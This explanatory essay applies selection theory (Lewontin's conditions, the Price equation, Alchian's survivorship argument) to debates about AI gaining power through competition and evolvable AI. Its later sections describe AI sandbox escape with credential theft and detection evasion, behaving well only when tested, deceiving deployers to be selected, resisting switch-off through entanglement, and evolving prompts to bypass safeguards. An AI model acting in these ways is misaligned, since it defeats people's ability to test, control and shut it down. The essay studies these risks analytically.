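# Differential selection and the comparison of AI systems to organisms and institutions

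## What selection is, and why it matters to the comparison

Differential selection is a change in the make-up of a population that happens because carriers of some traits survive, or leave copies, more often than carriers of others. Biologists use the idea to explain how organisms came to fit their surroundings, and social scientists have applied it to firms, customs and states. It also figures in a dispute about whether AI systems could gain great power without anyone, including the systems themselves, having planned it.

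The dispute starts from a comparison of AI systems to organisms and institutions. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food by a short rule. It keeps swimming while the sugar gets richer and tumbles off in a new direction when it gets thinner. The cell has no map and no plan to fill a gut, but its descendants fill it anyway. A retail chain may price everything at a fixed markup, open a branch wherever a rival's branch looks busy and promote whoever met last year's target, and its growth may owe more to these habits than to any strategy. A state taxes, keeps records and garrisons its borders through offices that follow their own procedures and sometimes work against one another. All three run on a heuristic bundle, meaning a set of simple rules of behaviour that together steer an organism, a firm or an AI system without an overall plan, and all three can accumulate resources that way.

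An AI system could resemble a bundle of habits rather than a single mind with a single goal and a plan for reaching it, which is what much writing about dangerous AI has pictured. For example, training might leave a software agent, a program in which a language model works through a task of many steps, with habits of retrying when something blocks it, requesting more computing time when a job runs slowly, and keeping spare copies of its work. None of these habits is a plan for power, but if bacteria and bureaucracies have been so successful with habits of this kind, AI systems might be too, and the absence of a master plan would be poor reassurance.

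The objection is that the comparison leaves out why the habits of bacteria and bureaucracies are good ones. Cells that swam away from sugar starved, and shops that priced below cost closed. The survivors' rules of thumb look clever because selection removed the carriers of worse rules and multiplied the carriers of better ones. An AI system's habits may not have gone through a comparable process. The strength of this objection depends on what selection can do and under which conditions.

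### Lewontin's three conditions

The statement that biologists and philosophers cite most often is by the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: different forms have different rates of survival and reproduction.
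3. Heredity: parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to later generations.

As long as all three conditions hold, the population will change. "Fitness" here means success in surviving and leaving offspring, not strength or merit.

The third principle, as Lewontin worded it in 1970, requires fitness to be heritable, which is slightly too strong. The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith gives a counterexample in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007). If tall individuals in one generation have more offspring than short ones and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer brings any advantage by then. So only the trait has to be heritable. Lewontin's later wording, which Godfrey-Smith prefers, requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.

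Lewontin's three conditions do not require genes. He pointed out that the correlation between parent and offspring could just as well be cultural, and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has since applied the conditions to AI systems. The conditions also do not require competition for scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can consume and one divides faster, its share of the total still rises. Godfrey-Smith adds that variation need not be random. Evolution by natural selection can work on variation that is already biased towards what is useful, though selection then explains less of the result. He also thinks the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance for biology. The conditions therefore cover both blind selection, in which no person chooses what reproduces or by what standard, and breeder selection, in which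 people decide which variants to copy.

Selection has two parts, the removal of individuals that do badly and the copying of those that do well, and copying can be enough by itself. People who reason about selection often consider only deaths, and two of Godfrey-Smith's cases show why that is a mistake. In the first, individuals of type B die of disease at a higher rate than individuals of type A, and nobody reproduces. The shares of the two types change, but he is inclined to deny that this alone is evolution by natural selection. He treats such culling as one part of the process, insufficient without the rest. In the second, every individual splits into two offspring of its own type, but type A individuals split faster. A's share grows even though every individual has exactly two offspring, and he counts this as a clear instance of evolution by natural selection.

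### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory late in a restless career, published an equation in 1970 that separates change due to selection from change of every other kind. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, gives an accessible account of it. Divide a population into types and let *i* stand for any one of them. The share of the population that belongs to type *i* at the start is $p_i$, and $z_i$ is that type's value on some trait, such as height. Some time later, the descendants of type *i* make up a share $p_i'$ of the new population, and their average value on the trait is $z_i'$. A survivor counts as its own descendant. The population average at the start is $\bar z = \sum p_i z_i$, where $\sum$ means "add up over all types", and $\Delta \bar z$ is the amount by which that average changes. Then

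$$\Delta \bar z = \left(\sum p_i' z_i - \sum p_i z_i\right) + \left(\sum p_i' z_i' - \sum p_i' z_i\right)$$

The first bracket is the selection term. It holds every type's trait at its old value while only the shares change, so it measures the change that occurs because some types leave more than their share of descendants. The second bracket is the transmission term. It uses the new shares and measures how far descendants differ from their ancestors for any reason, including mutation, wear, teaching and sloppy copying.

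Biologists often write the equation more compactly. Define the relative fitness of a type as $w_i = p_i'/p_i$, which is above 1 for a type that gained share and below 1 for a type that lost it, and write $\Delta z_i$ for $z_i' - z_i$. The equation becomes, as Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it,

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i) + \mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)$$

Here Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together, and E is the average across the starting population. Selection raises the average value of a trait to the extent that types with more of it gain a larger share of the population.

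In Mann's illustration, a shopper chooses among three apples of quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, an average of 0.5. She takes the best one, so the average rises to 0.9, and all of the 0.4 gain is due to selection. If she also handles every apple roughly while choosing, and each loses 0.05, the apple she takes has a quality of 0.85. The selection term is still 0.4, the transmission term is −0.05, and the total change is 0.35. Price's concept of selection is broad enough to include this example, even though no apple reproduced.

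The equation follows from its definitions by rearrangement, so it cannot be false and predicts nothing. Gardner concedes this but values the equation as a general definition of selection. *The Value of Price*, a recent article in *Biological Theory*, concludes that the equation describes evolutionary change but does not explain it. A description is still useful for the comparison with AI, since much of the disagreement is over which of the equation's two terms a given change belongs to.

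### A thousand firms

Suppose there are 1,000 firms, and 100 of them follow some rule A, say keeping three months' wages in reserve. In each round of hard times 90% of the A-firms survive and 80% of the others do. After one round 90 A-firms and 720 others remain, so A's share has gone from 10% to 90 out of 810, or about 11%. If nobody founds new firms, the share reaches about 27% after ten rounds and 79% after thirty. (All these figures are averages, and a single run would scatter around them.)

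The first round can be checked against the Price equation. The trait *z* is 1 for a firm that follows A and 0 for a firm that does not, so the average of *z* is A's share, 0.1 at the start. Overall, 81% of firms survive. The relative fitness *w* is 0.9/0.81, or 1.111, for A-firms and 0.8/0.81, or 0.988, for the others. The average of *w* times *z* is 0.1 × 1.111 = 0.111. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 1 × 0.1, leaves a covariance of 0.011. Surviving firms keep their rule, so the transmission term is zero. The equation therefore gives a rise of 1.1 percentage points, the same as the count.

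The 79% is less impressive than it sounds, because only about five of the thousand firms remain after thirty rounds, four of them with rule A. Culling has improved the average by removing almost all the firms, and a few dozen rounds later none will be left.

If newcomers fill the vacant places, one in ten of them follows A, as in the original mix. In the first round 190 firms close and 19 of their replacements follow A, so A ends the round with 109 firms. A's share then rises slowly and levels off near 18%, because an A-firm lasts ten rounds on average and any other firm lasts five. Multiplying each group's share of newcomers by its average lifetime gives A 0.1 × 10 = 1 part of the market and the rest 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 parts, so A has one part in 5.5.

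In a third version, each newcomer copies the rule of a randomly chosen survivor. A's share grows as it does in the market without newcomers, but the number of firms stays at 1,000. After thirty rounds 792 firms follow A, and after fifty rounds about 976 do.

| Who fills the vacant places | A's share after 1 round | After 10 | After 30 | In the long run | Firms left after 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
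| Nobody | 11.1% | 26.5% | 79.2% | no firms left | about 5 |
| Newcomers with the original mix | 10.9% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 18.2% | 1,000 |
| Newcomers who copy survivors | 11.1% | 26.5% | 79.2% | 100% | 1,000 |

In the second row, selection continues even after A's share settles at 18.2%. Each cull raises A's share among the survivors to 20%, a selection term of 1.8 points. The newcomers, who ignore what the survivors do, then lower it by 1.8 points, and that loss is the transmission term. A market can therefore keep removing bad firms indefinitely, with selection as strong as ever, without improving any further.

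This bookkeeping counts newcomers as offspring of the surviving firms, even though the newcomers don't resemble them. We could instead treat each newcomer as the successor of the closed firm it replaced. Every place would then have exactly one successor, so every *w* would be 1 and the transmission term would account for the whole change. Gardner's derivation assigns each offspring to exactly one parent, and the equation doesn't determine which. The parent is obvious for bacteria, but identifying it takes an argument for firms and for AI models whose makers build them partly out of earlier models.

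### Sorting and accumulating

Culling without heredity only shifts a population towards the better types already in it, and the shift lasts no longer than the survivors do. Heredity allows gains to accumulate. Suppose one firm discovers a rule, B, in round 30 that raises its chance of surviving each round to 95%. If newcomers arrive with the old mix of rules, B disappears when that firm does, after 20 rounds on average. If newcomers copy survivors, the expected number of firms with B grows by about 8% a round at first, so there are more firms in which a later improvement on B could arise. Biologists use the term cumulative selection for repeated selection in which heredity preserves each gain.

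Selection also needs new variants to keep raising average fitness. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) restates the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher's classic result that, without mutation, average fitness rises only until it equals the highest fitness in the original population. In the thousand firms, that maximum is a 90% survival rate, and only a new rule such as B can raise it.

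Heredity comes in degrees, and even a little makes a difference. If half the newcomers copy a survivor and the other half arrive with the old mix, A settles at about 45% of the market. If nine in ten copy, it settles at about 91%. So the useful question about any population is how faithfully its successors copy survivors, which is one reason philosophers speak of degrees of Darwinian process.

Price (1995) distinguished two main concepts of selection in science. The older one is sorting, or picking a subset out of a set, as the shopper does. Hodgson and Knudsen, in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, apply the same distinction to social life. Knudsen, in *The role of selection processes in organizational evolution*, built a simple model of evolving organisations and found that its results depended heavily on whether selection picked subsets or worked through successors.

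The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the distinction to criticize loose talk of evolution. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (Yudkowsky, 2007) compares the weeding out of incompetent companies to the disappearance of short-lived stars. We are more likely to see long-burning stars in the night sky, but they do not pass the feature on to new stars, so we should not expect stars to develop intricate machinery for burning longer. Yudkowsky's requirements for developing such machinery are much stricter than Lewontin's: things that replicate, large differences among them both in character and in how much they replicate, a lasting correlation between the two, accurate inheritance over long stretches, frequent births, and many repetitions of all this. He gives the example of a gene with a 3% advantage, which has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population instead of dying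 out by bad luck, and takes some 768 generations to spread if it does. He argues that companies are weeded out but hardly inherit, and that their complex features come mainly from the people who design them.

A reader's comment under the essay shows a limit of this argument. Those requirements apply to building complex new structures, but a population can change in important ways without any. The reader imagines tiny self-copying robots with a built-in switch that halts the copying. One faulty robot whose offspring lack the switch would be enough to start runaway growth in a single step of selection. The objection to the comparison is therefore strongest against the claim that AI systems will acquire complex, well-adapted sets of habits for gaining power. It is weaker where some systems already have a simple harmful trait that only has to become common.

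### Selection among systems and learning within one

No firm among the thousand ever changed its rule, but real managers do change rules, and the results can look just like selection. Suppose no firm closes, and in each round 2% of the firms without A adopt it. After ten rounds A's share is 26.5%, the same to the first decimal as in the market that copied survivors. Anyone who saw only the tenth round could not tell whether firms had closed or managers had learned, though by round thirty the shares differ, at 51% in this market and 79% in the other. The Price equation does distinguish the two cases, because when every firm survives, every *w* is 1, the selection term is zero, and the entire rise is in the transmission term.

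Computer scientists call learning within one system an inner loop and selection among many systems an outer loop. The objection to the comparison concerns the outer loop. One possible reply is that the inner loop can do the same job. It can do so only if a warning arrives before the damage is fatal, as when a company drops a bad pricing rule without going under. A bacterium cannot learn by trial that a poison kills, but its lineage can come to avoid the poison if some cells already happened to avoid it and passed the tendency on.

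Whether a process is learning or selection also depends on what one counts as the individual. In the clonal theory of immunity, as Lewontin describes it, the body contains many types of cell, each making its own antibody, and when a foreign substance fits one type, that type multiplies. This is selection among the cells, but for the person who becomes immune it happens within one lifetime, much as learning does. Lewontin reads tumours the same way, as fast-dividing cells that crowd out their neighbours inside one body.

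Deliberate design, like learning, is part of transmission rather than selection. In Harris's model of AI systems that design their own successors, a program may have little in common with even its immediate successors, while people decide how much computing power each program's descendants get. Fitness need not rise under these rules. Harris's simplest example is a single line in which each program produces exactly one kind of successor. There are no competing programs to select among, so whether each program is better or worse than its predecessor depends entirely on what that predecessor designed.

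### Four questions for any case

Gardner identifies four elements in any claim of selection: the unit that undergoes it, the arena or population in which it happens, the character that changes, and the target, which is the measure of success that drives the change. These elements and the transmission term lead to four questions to ask about a firm, a bacterium or an AI system.

Selection requires several things of the same kind that differ in the respect that matters. If a thousand copies of one program all have the same habits, selection cannot favor one copy's habits over another's.

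The market that stuck at 18% differed from the one that A took over in what successors inherited. Describing that inheritance requires saying who descends from whom and how faithfully traits are passed on.

A process may remove a whole firm, one product line, or a single habit in a company that carries on. Only removing whole firms culls the population of firms. When a company abandons a habit, the change is selection only if the population being studied is habits rather than firms.

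The thousand firms survived or failed on solvency alone, so the result would be the same whether or not rule A was honest or useful to customers. A rule for hiding losses from lenders would have spread just as fast if it had raised survival from 80% to 90%.

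## The view that AI lacks the selection that made simple rules powerful

Written out as an argument, the objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In nature and in markets, heuristic bundles gain power mainly because the bundles that fail disappear.
2. We see only the survivors, so simple rules look more potent than they are.
3. Nothing removes and copies deployed AI systems in a comparable way.
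4. So the precedents give little reason to expect the habits of AI systems to add up to power.

Someone who accepts the conclusion can still fear AI systems on other grounds, but cannot cite bacteria, retail chains and states as proof that habits without a plan are enough. Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, gave the reasoning behind the first two premises in 1950, long before the dispute about AI.

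### Travellers without a map

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, wanted to do economics without assuming that firms maximise profit. When the future is uncertain, every action has a range of possible outcomes, so managers can't know which action will be most profitable. Economists can instead study which firms survive. Firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whether the result came from reasoning or accident. A firm doesn't need to make the largest possible profit, only to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf.

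He illustrates this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago by roads they choose at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only the travellers on that road are still moving. An onlooker might call them wise or far-sighted, although they were merely lucky. If the stations moved to a different road, some of the stranded travellers could drive on and the pattern of traffic would change, even though no traveller had changed route.

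Suppose 10,000 travellers leave Chicago, each picking one of twenty roads on a whim, and only one road lets them keep going. About 500 would continue, and all of them would report that picking on a whim had worked, although it worked for only one in twenty of those who set out. Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a method only by the cases that came through it. An AI system whose habits have not yet been tested is like a traveller just leaving Chicago, so the relevant success rate is the one in twenty for everyone who set out.

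Alchian borrowed another example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. By Alchian's figures, a hundred or so pairs would still be playing after ten years and, if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen after a thousand. (The standard formula gives nearer 80 and 8.) A business that has lasted a century may therefore have survived by luck alone. Alchian holds that we can infer nothing from its age until we know how many businesses started, and how large, risky and frequent their commitments were.

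The road with petrol was the better road, but the pairs who tossed for a thousand years had no better way of tossing. In the Price equation, the choice of road covaries with survival, but nothing about a coin-tosser does. The premise that removal made rules powerful therefore depends on cases like the travellers, while the premise that rules look better than they are is strongest in cases like the coin-tossers. Both premises can be partly true of firms, but the more a firm's long life was due to luck, the less its pricing rule contributed to it.

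Firms also copy one another, which Alchian treats as the economic counterpart of heredity. Managers who cannot work out the best action imitate whatever successful firms seem to have in common. Alchian uses this imitation to explain conventional markups, the habit of following a rival's prices and "orthodox" accounting ratios. So a retail chain's fixed markup may be a rule that raised the odds of survival, or merely one that a lucky firm happened to follow and others copied.

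Alchian's paper does not justify the word "mainly" in the first premise. He removed foresight from his model to show how much order could appear without it, then added it back. He wrote that motivation and foresight are sufficient but not necessary, and denied having argued that they are absent. *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a historical study of the paper, reports that evolutionary economists hail it for reviving their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profit. On the mainstream reading, the market filters firms so well that the survivors behave much as if they had calculated how to maximise profit. That would strongly support the first premise, but it depends on evidence about real firms that Alchian did not offer.

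### The missing survival instinct

*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, gives the popular form of the claim that AI lacks this history. It defines intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and argues that intelligence does not supply the goal. Natural selection built survival and reproduction into animals' nervous systems as instincts, and intelligence emerged because it served them. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Zador and LeCun think humans link intelligence with domination because the two went together in their own ancestors, who were often violent primates. Intelligence can help an animal dominate, as horns can, but neither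 creates the urge. Female Asian elephants are among the most intelligent animals and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare AI with intelligent aliens. They point out that an alien species would probably be a product of natural selection, so humans would have reason to expect it to be selfish and hungry for power. Optimists like Zador and LeCun think this reason does not apply to an intelligence that people build. Some critics reply that AI systems do undergo selection. Others reply that survival and resources are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system would seek them without any instinct to do so. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument in an online exchange about Zador and LeCun's essay, archived as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell,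 Bengio, Zador, and More*. He gave the example of a robot that cannot fetch coffee if it is dead.

However, the essay does little to weaken the comparison with bacteria and firms. Zador and LeCun deny that AI systems will want to dominate, but writers who compare AI systems to bacteria claim that a system can accumulate power without wanting it. A reader could accept the essay's whole argument about instincts and still expect a system with a bundle of useful habits to gather resources.

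### What selection acts on in machine learning

More recent versions of the argument accept that AI undergoes some selection. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2025) argues that the difference lies in what selection acts on. In biology it acts on whole organisms. An organism that fails to maintain itself passes nothing on, so self-preservation is a precondition for every other trait. In machine learning, selection acts on parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), architectures, training procedures and the choice of data. Developers and their algorithms keep whatever does well at the tasks people care about, and they do not select for the system's own persistence.

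Drexler adds that information is passed on differently in AI development than in evolution. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce error, so even a poor intermediate state helps to show what to change next. An organism that dies early affects later generations only by leaving no offspring. Useful designs also spread between unrelated AI systems through publications and shared code, whereas bats could never adopt the wings that birds evolved. It is also often unclear what counts as an individual, since one application may call dozens of models for a few moments each, leaving no lasting entity that could survive or fail.

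Drexler concludes that, by default, AI systems apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or role and do not pursue ends of their own. He does not treat this as a guarantee. Language models learn from text by people who value their lives and seek power, and they can reproduce those patterns when the context brings them up. He also lists reinforcement learning (training by reward), some architectures and economic pressure as routes to what he calls contingent agency, which is goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour that arises from particular conditions and that designers can therefore address. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, notes that he does not consider agents impossible, and lists the circumstances in which people would want them among the topics he neglects. That gap is significant here because habits might accumulate in a software agent working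 on a long task.

In *What Does AI Want?*, a 2026 essay, Boudry argues that deception by AI lacks the feedback loop behind deception in organisms. A moth with deceptive markings has no idea that it is deceiving anyone, and neither do its genes. But the genes have "interests" in Boudry's sense, because their future prevalence depends on how well the deception works. A language model in service has no such stake, because its propagation doesn't depend on whether it succeeds in deceiving a user. Boudry concludes that training has produced only the appearance of deception, with no self-interest behind it, though he grants that the appearance can be worrying enough.

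The qualification "once it is in service" is important because propagation does depend on success if a provider withdraws a model that customers dislike and trains the next one on records of a model they liked. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a hypothetical "deployment influence seeker", an AI whose ultimate aim is to be selected for deployment by whatever means. Such a system would have a motive to deceive the people who choose which models to deploy. Boudry's claim is more defensible for a single copy in a single conversation than for a lineage of models.

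### Drives and effectiveness

A drive is a standing motive, such as a motive to stay in existence. Effectiveness is whether a system's habits succeed in obtaining resources or influence, regardless of what it wants. The absence of selection bears directly on drives. Organisms have survival drives because they inherited traits that helped their ancestors survive. If nothing in the training or use of AI systems favours persistence, the analogy gives no reason to expect such drives in them. Imitation of human text might still produce them, but that argument rests on how language models learn rather than on the comparison to bacteria.

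Removing those who follow bad rules only changes who is left, and does not make any rule more effective. In Alchian's story, the drivers on the petrol road would get just as far if a breakdown truck rescued everyone else. So without removal, the average AI habit should be worse than the average habit of a surviving firm, but some AI habits could still be very good. If one habit in twenty works, and a hundred systems each pick a habit independently, the chance that at least one picks a habit that works is over 99%.

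Power is much less likely to arise by chance if it takes many habits that all have to be right. Suppose the travellers face ten forks in a row, each with twenty roads, of which one is correct. A random route succeeds about once in ten trillion attempts. If new travellers can start from the last fork that somebody passed, as successors do when they copy survivors, it takes about twenty tries per fork, or about 200 in all. Without cumulative selection, then, AI systems are unlikely to acquire a long set of such habits by accident, but a single fault, such as the self-copying robots' missing switch, doesn't require so many lucky steps.

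On Drexler's own account, however, training tunes parameters for success at tasks, so an agent's habit of retrying when something blocks it, or of asking for more computing time, could already be effective when training ends. Selection among competing agents would then not be needed to weed out ineffective habits. His account therefore strengthens the objection about drives but weakens it about effectiveness.

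It is uncertain whether habits that work on training tasks would also help an AI gain power outside training. Selection fits a rule only to the conditions under which the selection happened, and the same is presumably true of training. *AI and the coming mental health zombie apocalypse* gives the example of green sea turtles, which did well for millions of years by eating whatever looked like a jellyfish or swaying algae, a rule that now fills their guts with plastic bags.

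Some recent evidence suggests that such habits can carry over. One of Boudry's readers objected that in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reader saw functional self-preservation in the way the agents stole credentials and set up short-lived environments to avoid detection. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. If METR is right, the agents' behavior can be explained without a survival drive, but their habits were still effective enough to breach a real company. However, an intrusion of a few days is far from lasting power.

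### Where the other views attack the argument

None of the writers discussed here disputes that we see only the survivors. But survivorship bias shows only that we should discount the precedents, and nobody can say by how much without a count of the failures.

The claim that power came mainly from the removal of failures is easier to attack, and states are its weakest case. Boudry and Friederich themselves class empires and human societies as marginal examples of Darwinian evolution, because they grow at different rates without clearly defined acts of reproduction. If states became powerful with so little selection, a shortage of selection is a poor reason to expect AI habits to stay harmless. Russell's coffee robot supports a similar conclusion, because a capable planner does not need to have evolved. Boudry replies in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that selection is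 a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures, while Russell's argument depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related. This is a fair answer about drives, but it does not address effectiveness.

Some critics accept that evolution has not produced today's AI behaviour but still reject the reassuring conclusion. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warn of evolvable AI, their term for AI whose components, learning rules or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that deception gives an AI system leverage over people whether it evolved or emerged from training. That leverage could help the system gain the ability to copy itself with heritable variation. On this view, AI systems may not undergo anything like natural selection today, but habits they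 acquired without it could help bring it about.

Most of the dispute is over whether AI lacks this selection today. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies selection to cognitive patterns within a single AI. These are computations that influence what the AI does, such as "if there is trash near the centre of view, grab it", and they gain or lose influence through selection even if no whole system ever disappears. The fact that AI models do not breed does not settle the question either. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026), in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, built a computer simulation as a proof of concept that natural selection can occur without reproduction, which philosophers had already argued on conceptual grounds.

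Boudry and Friederich grant that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but compare the process to the domestication of animals, in which people can select for docility. Their paper responds to Hendrycks, who expects competition among the companies that build and use AI to favour selfish systems, whatever individual developers would prefer.

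## The view that competition already puts AI under natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that companies and armies already select among deployed AI systems, dropping the losers and copying the winners, and that competition leaves them little freedom to do otherwise. He also argues that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If he is right on both counts, the most influential AI agents will be selfish, and a careful developer who builds an unselfish agent won't prevent this, because less careful developers' agents will displace it.

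Behaviour is "selfish" in the technical sense used here if it helps an agent's own information to spread, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. A lion that kills another male's cubs can mate sooner with their mother and father more cubs of its own. Lions do this without intending to maximise their fitness, and it causes about a quarter of cub deaths. Hendrycks applies the word this way to an AI system that automates a task and leaves a person jobless, even if the system has no idea what a person is. His argument therefore doesn't depend on AI systems having a survival instinct, the absence of which reassures Zador and LeCun.

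### Matching Lewontin's conditions to AI agents

Hendrycks expects AI agents to vary widely. He thinks many agents are more likely to spread gradually than a single system is to suddenly become all-powerful. Companies and armies want agents for different purposes, and a group of differing models usually predicts better than any one of them. He also expects agents to differ in restraint, since one company might tell its agent never to break the law while a less scrupulous one might tell its agent not to get caught.

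He calls heredity "retention", and it only requires each generation of AI systems to copy, learn from or be influenced by an earlier one. A developer may adapt an existing model, or an AI may write training data for its successor. Even a model trained from scratch qualifies, because engineers reuse the architectures, data sets and training environments that worked before.

An AI system's fitness is the degree to which it propagates. Accurate and cheap systems attract more users. Systems that only appear useful may attract them too, because people reward a model for answers they believe to be true, which can teach it to flatter them. Hendrycks also imagines two AIs, one easy to switch off and the other so entangled in an organisation's daily work that switching it off would be inconvenient. The organisation is more likely to switch off the first, so the second is more likely to persist.

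Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of the whole process outside biology. Browsers added features such as tabs and pop-up blockers, users moved to the browsers they preferred, and rivals copied the successful designs. Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022 and now promotes Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. A design can therefore die out while its maker survives. This helps Hendrycks answer the objection that AI lacks culling, since customers can abandon a model without bankrupting its developer.

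However, the same example counts against the story of the two AIs. Microsoft had made Internet Explorer hard to remove, and some websites required it, which gave it an advantage for some years. People still abandoned it once it became slow, unreliable and insecure.

### Why developers would hand over decisions

People could refuse to copy selfish systems, and Hendrycks explains why they wouldn't with a story he labels speculative. Companies begin by giving AI systems small tasks and checking the results carefully. After months or years without finding anything to correct, they drop the checks to save money. A firm whose AI has written good advertisements from detailed instructions for a year then simply asks it for a new campaign. Open-ended tasks require resources and authority, so the firm gives the AI access to bank accounts, control over other AIs and the power to hire and fire. Companies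 that refuse to do this lose to their competitors.

States face harsher competitive pressure. Suppose a government at war believes that using autonomous weapons carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, but that it will certainly lose the war if only the enemy gives its weapons more autonomy. Hendrycks thinks a rational government might accept the 10% risk. The figures are invented, and the conclusion holds only if the government considers defeat nearly as bad as losing control, but he points out that people fighting a war often see it as a struggle for existence.

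His historical evidence is that AI developers have given up some transparency and control at each step to gain performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. The deep learning systems of the 2010s performed better and could do more, but even their makers could not fully follow their reasoning. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had neither planned nor predicted.

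I think this is the best support for his claim that competition can spread a trait that nobody wanted. But opacity spread because it came with better performance, and the opaque systems did nothing to resist replacement. Selfish traits would spread the same way only if they also came with better performance.

Hendrycks thinks competition favours AI agents that are able to break the law. Such an agent may seldom do so, but it will do better than a law-abiding one whenever breaking the law would help it and nobody would notice. Deceiving others and gathering resources also help with many tasks. He doubts that testing would weed such agents out. Volkswagen fitted its cars with software that cut emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road, so passing the tests did not show that a car's emissions were low in normal driving. Human societies have punished aggression and deceit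 for thousands of generations without eliminating either, because many people with those tendencies restrain themselves whenever they are likely to be caught. An AI that can recognise a test could likewise restrain itself while being tested.

### Kinship, reciprocity and the speed of copying

Natural selection has also produced vampire bats that share blood with hungry neighbours and ants that work for a colony without breeding. Hendrycks concludes that most of the mechanisms behind such behaviour would fail to protect people from AI systems.

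Reciprocity is one reason an animal or a person may help another. The helper may expect the favour to be returned, or may want to gain a good reputation. Both require the other party to have something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to offer them, and Hendrycks expects AI systems far more capable than humans to have as little reason to cooperate with us. Those systems might still reciprocate with one another.

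Kinship works through shared genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule is that selection favours helping a relative when

$$rB > C$$

where $C$ is the cost to the helper, $B$ is the benefit to the relative, both counted in offspring, and $r$ is how closely the two are related. For full siblings $r$ is one half, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. When $r$ is close to zero, practically no benefit is large enough. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) He notes that people are much more closely related to cows than to AI systems. Copies of one AI model, on the other hand, would be close relatives, so kin selection would favour loyalty among them.

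Competition between groups can also reward cooperation within each group. Hendrycks replies that a group of AI systems would gain nothing from including humans who added no value, and that such competition makes groups more vicious towards outsiders, as it does among chimpanzees. He places more hope in incentives, an artificial conscience built into the system, and institutions through which cooperating AIs restrain the rest.

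Hendrycks's argument about reciprocity applies only once AI systems can do without people. They currently depend on people for chips, electricity and customers, and he allows that reciprocity might make sense for AIs about as capable as a human. While that dependence lasts, treating users well is one way for a system to get copied. The failure of reciprocity therefore cannot explain how selfish agents would come to dominate in the first place, and that part of the argument has to rest on competition between companies.

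He thinks speed makes this more urgent. Evolution depends on the number of generations rather than years. A human generation takes decades, whereas a program can be ready to copy again in seconds. He writes that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within one human lifetime. A billion generations in eighty years would mean a new one every two and a half seconds.

How fast selection works depends on what counts as a generation. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene with a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population. At one generation a minute, that would take about thirteen hours. If a generation is a new version of a company's main model, and the company releases two a year, it would take 384 years. A generation also requires more than copying, since something has to make some copies spread more than others. If customers decide once a year whether to renew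 a contract, selection by customers happens once a year, however quickly the software can be copied.

### Evolvable AI

Some parts of an AI system change much faster than others. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry allow for this in *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), where they use the term "evolvable AI" for systems whose parts and learning rules can evolve. The thing that evolves need not be a whole model. It may be as small as a prompt, the written instructions that steer a language model, and a prompt can go through many rounds of variation and selection while the model stays the same.

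They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people decide what counts as success and control which variants reproduce, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens. In the second, variants spread because they persist, take resources or evade restrictions, even if nobody wanted those traits.

Breeder scenarios already exist. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a summary of the article in The Brighter Side of News, gives several of its examples. In Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, researchers improved prompts by repeatedly varying them and keeping the better ones. In AutoML-Zero, selection acted on the learning rule, as short programs built from basic mathematical operations evolved until they rediscovered central ideas of machine learning. Other researchers have used evolutionary search to find prompts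 that get round a model's safeguards, which is still breeding in the article's sense, even though the goal is harmful.

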